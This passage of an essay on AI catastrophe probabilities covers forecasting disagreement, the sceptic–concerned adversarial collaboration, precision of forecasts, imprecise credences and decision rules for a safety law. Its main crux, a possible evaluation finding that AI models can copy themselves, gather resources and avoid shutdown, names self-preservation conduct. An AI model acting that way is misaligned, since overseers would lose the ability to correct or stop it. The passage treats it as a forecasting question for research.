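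The new scenario's share also depends on how well it fits what people already know. If it made the history of AI so far half as likely as the other two futures did, its share would fall from 10% to about 5.3%, and the total risk would be 7.4%. The framework does not require the share to start at 10%, so two people who hear of the scenario at the same moment can coherently give it 0.1% and 40%.

Considering new possibilities can also lower an estimate of risk. In the collaboration, one concerned participant lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after adding government regulation, which they had left out of their model. One sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because of a possibility they had overlooked, that a collapse this century could make extinction nearly certain later. They then went down to 0.2% after working out that the definition's economic threshold implied the deaths of at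 least 85% of people. None of these changes required a new fact about AI.

### Arguments that people went looking for

The number of arguments for a conclusion is weak evidence if people would have produced them whether or not it was true. Suppose an organisation pays a writer to find ten plausible arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe. The writer has a 95% chance of succeeding if a catastrophe is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. Reading all ten should raise a 10% credence only to about 10.5%. A reader who treats each argument as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 will end up at 87%. The writer's failure would be more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and should lower the credence from 10% to about 5%.

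If readers can check an argument completely, as they can with a proof, it doesn't matter who found it or how it was selected. But readers can't fully check most arguments about AI, and a wider search is more likely to find a bad one that looks sound. If a careful reader misses the flaw in one of every hundred bad arguments, and advocates produce 200 bad arguments, there is an 87% chance that at least one will look sound to that reader. Advocates will then repeat the arguments that look sound.

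The collaboration's sceptics had reason to make this kind of correction. The organisers asked them to read material on existential risk from AI that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on the risk. Such a programme is a good way to learn the case for concern. But because the organisers had set out to present that case, the sceptics could infer little from its existence and had to judge it by its content.

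### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the collaboration in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks, the two groups debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

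| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move towards the concerned group. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. But three of those six cited growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public, or the prospect of regulation, and these reasons had as much to do with that spring's news as with the sceptics' arguments. No comparison group followed the same news without the debates, so we can't tell how much of the small movement came from the arguments.

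One sceptic multiplied their estimate by ten purely by thinking. They reckoned that they had about a 50% chance of revising it in the next seven years, almost certainly upwards, and realised that, by conservation of expected evidence, their present estimate might be too low.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since the two groups gave similar lists when the organisers asked for each side's best arguments. Incoherence doesn't explain it either. Only six of the 647 sets of conditional forecasts still broke the probability axioms after participants had a chance to revise them.

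### The cruxes

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four questions. The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

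Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% |
| Risk if there is such a finding | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if there isn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points. It would widen to about 30 points after such a finding and narrow to about 19 without one. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two cases by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities and calculate that learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap on average.

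That figure depends on whose probabilities one uses. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities, because a coherent person can't expect their own estimate to fall and Blake's estimate hardly changes. It shrinks to 20.9 points under Blake's probabilities, because Blake thinks the finding is less likely than Yael does and so expects Yael's estimate to fall. Each side can rationally expect the other's estimate to move toward its own while expecting no change in its own.

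Other questions would move people further apart. The concerned group would be much less worried if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their own estimates of the risk, but this would make no difference to the median sceptic. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group mostly treats a change of mind as evidence only when it comes from people whose reasoning it already trusts.

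The participants even disagreed about what rapid economic growth would imply about the risk. Ten thought a catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year by 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four saw no difference. One concerned participant put the risk at 60% given such growth, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Another put it at 1%, because the question counted only growth from AI under human control.

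### Whether the participants were irrational

Despite their different headline figures, both sides expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The two groups also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40% respectively, to AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery within a thousand years. But the concerned group placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over centuries.

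Much of their disagreement was about how far to trust long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave these some weight, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. Suppose the case for concern, if sound, would make the risk 40%. By the formula for flawed arguments, a total estimate of 0.12% then leaves at most a 0.3% chance that the case is sound. One of the concerned participants, summarising the sceptics' side, wrote that arguments of this type are often wrong, but the 0.12% estimate requires at least a 99.7% chance that this one is wrong.

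A sceptic could reply that the case has many steps, and that six steps with a 38% chance each, given the earlier ones, multiply to 0.3%. That would be coherent, though, as noted earlier, people who multiply many steps may underestimate the later ones. The concerned group's 20% restricts it less. If the case for safety would bring the risk down to 0.1%, someone at 20% can still give that case an 80% chance of being sound.

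Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have equal credences if each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. This theorem can make disagreement that survives long discussion look irrational, but it also assumes logical omniscience, and the groups in the collaboration started with different priors. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that discussion and reading gave the groups little new evidence about what AI will do. The sceptics had also already seen some of the arguments in the 2022 tournament, and had no reason to update on those twice.

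New data might not have converted many people either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents, in many cases on joint studies. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories.

The collaboration's results could therefore come from two groups of coherent people reasoning carefully from different starting points. They could equally come from people defending the views of their friends and colleagues, which the researchers also consider possible. One sign of trouble is that concerned participants often said particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet some changed them substantially when governments began to pay attention. A better test would be to ask people how far they would move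 their estimates if they could find no flaw in an argument, and then show them the argument. Someone who said they would go from 0.1% to 2%, found no flaw and stayed at 0.1% would have to explain why.

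## Whether a single number claims too much precision

Someone whose credences are coherent, and who responds sensibly to news and arguments, may still hear the complaint that "3%" claims more knowledge than anyone has. People who say this can mean quite different things:

- No method produced the number.
- Its digits are finer than the forecaster's judgement, since nobody can tell a 3% risk from a 4% one.
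- It doesn't show how much evidence the forecaster has.
- It gives a guess more authority in politics than the guess has earned.

Fixing one problem with an estimate may not fix the others. For example, replacing "3%" with "1% to 10%" removes false precision, but the range may be just as much of a guess.

### No precedent, theory or track record

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these forecasts, though they don't object to them as an academic exercise. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast to the public, and a probability alone is not an explanation. For example, nobody would act on an unexplained 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a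 sceptic and argue that all of them fail for human extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar cases, as car insurers do. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

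A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones. They then use physics and data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and government, for which no comparable theory exists.

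Finally, a good track record may not justify a forecaster's precise estimate, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI, and forecasts about 2100 take too long to score. Narayanan and Kapoor add that exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also finds no standard way to calculate p(doom). Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that there is no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk. They contrast AI with nuclear power, where a 1975 study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking the disaster down into smaller failures. This method works when engineers can list the possible failures in advance.

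Narayanan and Kapoor accept, though, that the lack of precedents is a matter of degree. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on what one compares it with. Weak comparisons make an estimate less reliable, but there is no clear point at which they make it worthless.

### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about tiny risks on a calculation. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it, and the second does too unless it is below 1%, in which case the second reports 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many forecasts it would take for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

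The 1% floor matters only for the one event in a hundred whose true probability is lower. Writing ε for the floor of 0.01, its average cost per forecast is

logarithmic score: ε² / 4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³ / 3 ≈ 0.00000033

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and the Brier score is the squared error. Luck makes both vary far more than this from one event to the next. With a variance of about 0.1, the average score over N forecasts has a standard deviation of √(0.1 / N), which must be much smaller than the cost of the floor. The required N is therefore on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, for the logarithmic score, and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. (Exact variances give about two billion and two trillion.)

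These totals are so large mainly because the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the chance variation cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. If every event has a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, and that outcome would have only a 5% chance if the 1% were right.

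A track record can therefore expose people who greatly exaggerate rare risks. Finding 300 events similar enough to extinction from AI is harder, again because precedents are missing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. They think unsure forecasters will report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% if the event happens. As they acknowledge in a footnote, however, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report about 5%. That estimate is not inflated, because it is also their coherent credence by the weighted-sum rule.

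### Unreliable in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to limit freedom must justify the probabilities they rely on. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. Price also argues that people can't avoid using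 rough expert probabilities when doing nothing is itself a choice.

A worked example shows why. Suppose a safety law would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the government values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion. The law is worth its cost if the risk is above

$50 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.5%

A government that accepts these figures and rejects the law to save money is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%, even if it never states a probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that describing scenarios without estimating their likelihood can't support trade-offs.

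However, rejecting the law shows only whether the government is acting as if the risk is above or below 0.5%, and the government might have other reasons for rejecting it, such as doubts about whether it would work. The law's benefit also depends on how much it would lower the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't show. Another reader of the essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be almost zero, but this would be no reason to stop deflecting them.

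Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the public deserves an explanation for a costly law. The public also deserves an explanation for inaction, and a government doesn't provide one by declining to say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

### How many digits carry information

Researchers can test whether the exact digits in a forecast improve its accuracy. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015. They divided the probability scale into equal bands, rounded each forecast to the middle of its band, and measured how much this increased the squared error. A seven-band scale corresponds to phrases that US intelligence analysts have used, such as "unlikely" and "even chance", and a three-band scale corresponds to low, medium and high confidence.

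| Average increase in error after rounding | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A few questions raise the superforecasters' averages, but their median increases were still 10%, 55% and 142%. Good forecasters' numbers therefore contain information that is lost when vague words replace them. The ability seems fairly easy to teach, since an hour of training in probability improved it, while education and numeracy made little difference.

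The average superforecaster in the study could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. The study doesn't show that anyone can tell 3% from 4%, but it found that rounding increased error most near 0% and 100%. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts in the lowest band to its midpoint of 7% increased their error by 86% on average. The same rounding would change both the 2022 tournament's superforecaster median of 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' upper quartile of 12% to 7%.

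It is unclear how far these results apply to AI catastrophe. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and their accuracy could then be checked against what happened. About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so they are little evidence of whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.01%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the forecasts closest to 0% and 100% slightly improved accuracy on the typical question, which suggests that many of those forecasts were too extreme.

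Published estimates of AI catastrophe risk probably justify at most one significant digit. The blogger who arrived at 17.42% could have reached 4.9% or 9.1% by averaging differently, so the ".42" is uninformative. Rounding every estimate to the nearest whole percentage point would also be a mistake, because it would turn 0.4% into zero and lead lawmakers to reject a law that is worth passing even if the risk is only 0.05%.

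### Numbers and political authority

Words can mislead officials as badly as numbers can. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) reports experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when people estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. The experiments are evidence against the fear that numbers make officials reckless. They don't show how officials would respond to a p(doom), partly because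 people disagree about whether restricting AI or leaving it alone is the risky action.

Narayanan and Kapoor think officials turn the numbers back into vague feelings anyway, and they recommend giving the numbers up. For example, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. But the number was useful here, because without it nobody would have known how differently Khan was using the word.

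### Sets of probabilities

Another response to false precision is to give a range. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator could put the chance of an AI model producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. If the evaluator also thinks some values in the range are more likely than others, they can average the values into a single credence. Someone with an imprecise credence declines to average the values, and the whole set of probabilities represents what they believe.

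When new evidence arrives, the person conditionalizes every probability in the set. Suppose the set runs from 1% to 20% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. The new set runs from 2.9% to 42.9%, a wider range. Strong enough evidence would narrow the range. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would move the original set to between 91% and 99.6%.

A person who represents complete ignorance by including every probability between 0 and 1 can never learn anything from evidence with a finite likelihood ratio. After evidence with a ratio of 1,000, the set still contains 1%, because a prior of about 0.001% has risen to that level. Every other value also remains in the set, since some prior always leads to it.

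The person can avoid this by leaving out the extremes. A set from 0.1% to 99.9% would then run from 50% to almost 100%, but if it had started at 0.01%, the new lower end would be 9%. The result depends heavily on the endpoints, which are themselves precise numbers that need justification.

Using a set of probabilities can also leave a decision unresolved. If an adviser's set runs from 0.1% to 10%, the expected benefit of the $50 billion safety law is anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion. The law is worth its cost at some of these probabilities but not at others, so the set alone doesn't determine whether to pass it. Cutting the cost to $20 billion would clearly improve the law but wouldn't settle the decision, because the lowest expected benefit would still be less than the cost.

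One response is to treat both options as acceptable, but this can lead people to turn down a sure profit. Suppose someone's credence in a binding AI treaty by 2035 is the range from 30% to 70%. They can buy a ticket for $45 that pays $100 if there is a treaty, and another for $45 that pays $100 if there isn't. Each ticket is worth between $30 and $70 to them, so they may decline both, although the pair costs $90 and is certain to pay $100. They could avoid this by considering the two offers together, which is harder when the offers arrive years apart.

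Stricter rules always produce a decision. A government could act on the highest probability of catastrophe in the set, or keep the status quo unless change is better under every probability. But then the decision depends only on one end of the range.

### Belief and Plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes measuring the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. It gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone who assumes the unseen sides resemble the seen ones would give a probability of 1/3.

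An expert can express a view about AI in the same way, with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't be (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N)

Two very different experts can then both report 25%:

| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
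| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert in the top row claims to know everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe fairly unlikely. The other expert has almost no evidence either way and can't rule out a catastrophe.

Lohn applies this to the concerned and sceptical groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration, whose median estimates began at 25% and 0.1%. Both groups could have had a Belief of 0.05% and differed only in how much evidence they saw against catastrophe. Nobody asked either group for its Belief, though their stated reasons suggest that they differed in that too.

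The formula for p gives an odd result for an expert who has slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance. If the expert scores these 0.25, 0 and 0.75, the formula gives a 100% probability of catastrophe. Dividing the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe avoids that, but it raises the second expert in the table from 25% to 49.9%. The two experts in the table therefore report the same probability only because of how Lohn's formula treats ignorance.

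Combining experts' judgments also creates problems. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 3% and contradict each other with a weight of 29%. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory part and rescales what remains, for a Belief of 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, for a Belief of 3%.

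Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts read the same article and each becomes 15% certain of catastrophe, with no certainty against it, either rule gives a combined Belief of 80%. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a form of geometric averaging, which leaves the 15% unchanged.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out a further paradox. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the first AI catastrophe will come from misuse and gives 1% to an accident. Another gives 99% to a rogue AI and 1% to an accident. An accident is the only cause both consider possible, so Dempster's rule gives it a combined probability of 100%. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result, because each expert gave zero to the cause the other thought most likely. If each had given that cause 0.1% instead, the combined probability of an accident would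 be about 5%.

Lohn calls such results an important shortcoming. He also acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probability, because analysts have less practice with them. His most practical suggestion, which doesn't require this arithmetic, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

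### A credence and how easily it would move

A forecaster can also keep a single credence and report how much new evidence would change it. A credence that would change little is called resilient. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times may have a very resilient credence of 50% in heads, while someone who has never seen the coin may give the same 50% and change it after a few tosses.

Suppose two advisers both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2%. The first thinks a year of research on controlling advanced AI would barely change that estimate. The second thinks the research has an 80% chance of lowering the estimate to 0.1% and a 20% chance of raising it to 9.6%. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 2%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The two advisers should accept the same bets today, but only the second has a strong reason to pay for the research.

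A dogmatic person's credence may be extremely resilient because they ignore evidence, so resilience is not a sign of accuracy. Reporting a credence's resilience is therefore most useful when the person specifies what evidence would move the credence and how far, so that others can later check whether it did.

### One law, several answers

The table applies each format to the $50 billion law, which is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%. The adviser's credence is 2%. The range is the earlier one, 0.1% to 10%. The values of C, N and I are 0.001, 0.049 and 0.95, which also give 2% by Lohn's formula.

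| What the adviser reports | How the government uses it | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Compares it with 0.5% | Pass the law |
| 2%, which a year of research would barely change | Considers waiting for the research | Pass the law now |
| 2%, which the research would change to 0.1% or 9.6% | Considers waiting for the research | Wait, if delay is cheap enough |
| 0.1% to 10% | Acts only if every probability favours the law | Keep the status quo |
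| 0.1% to 10% | Acts on the highest probability | Pass the law |
| Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 95.1% | Compares Belief with 0.5% | Reject the law |
| Belief 0.1%, Plausibility 95.1% | Compares Plausibility with 0.5% | Pass the law |

Passing the law now has an expected net benefit of $150 billion (2% of $10 trillion, minus the law's $50 billion cost). If the government waits and its credence falls to 0.1%, it doesn't pass the law and saves that cost. If its credence rises to 9.6%, it passes the law for an expected net benefit of $910 billion. The second outcome has a 20% chance, so waiting has an expected net benefit of $182 billion before subtracting the costs of delay and research. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than about a sixth of the law's benefit and the research is cheap.

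The range and the Belief–Plausibility pair each lead to opposite decisions, depending on which decision rule the government adopts. Neither format specifies the rule, so an official could pick one that supports the decision they already prefer. A single credence leaves less room for this, though officials can still look for an adviser whose credence supports that decision.

The decision also depends on the law's cost. If the law cost $5 billion, the break-even risk would be 0.05%, and the government in every row would pass it at once. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on this kind of case when it argues that even a 1% chance of dangerous technology within a decade justifies precautions. If the law cost $2 trillion, the break-even risk would be 20%, and only the government that acts on Plausibility would pass it.

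Some choices don't require a probability of catastrophe. A commenter on *Probabilities Prioritization and Bayesian Mindset* imagines a decision maker who wants to halve a risk and doesn't care whether it starts at 27.45%. If two laws cost the same and have no other effects, one that halves the risk is better than one that removes a tenth of it, whether the risk is 0.01% or 99%.
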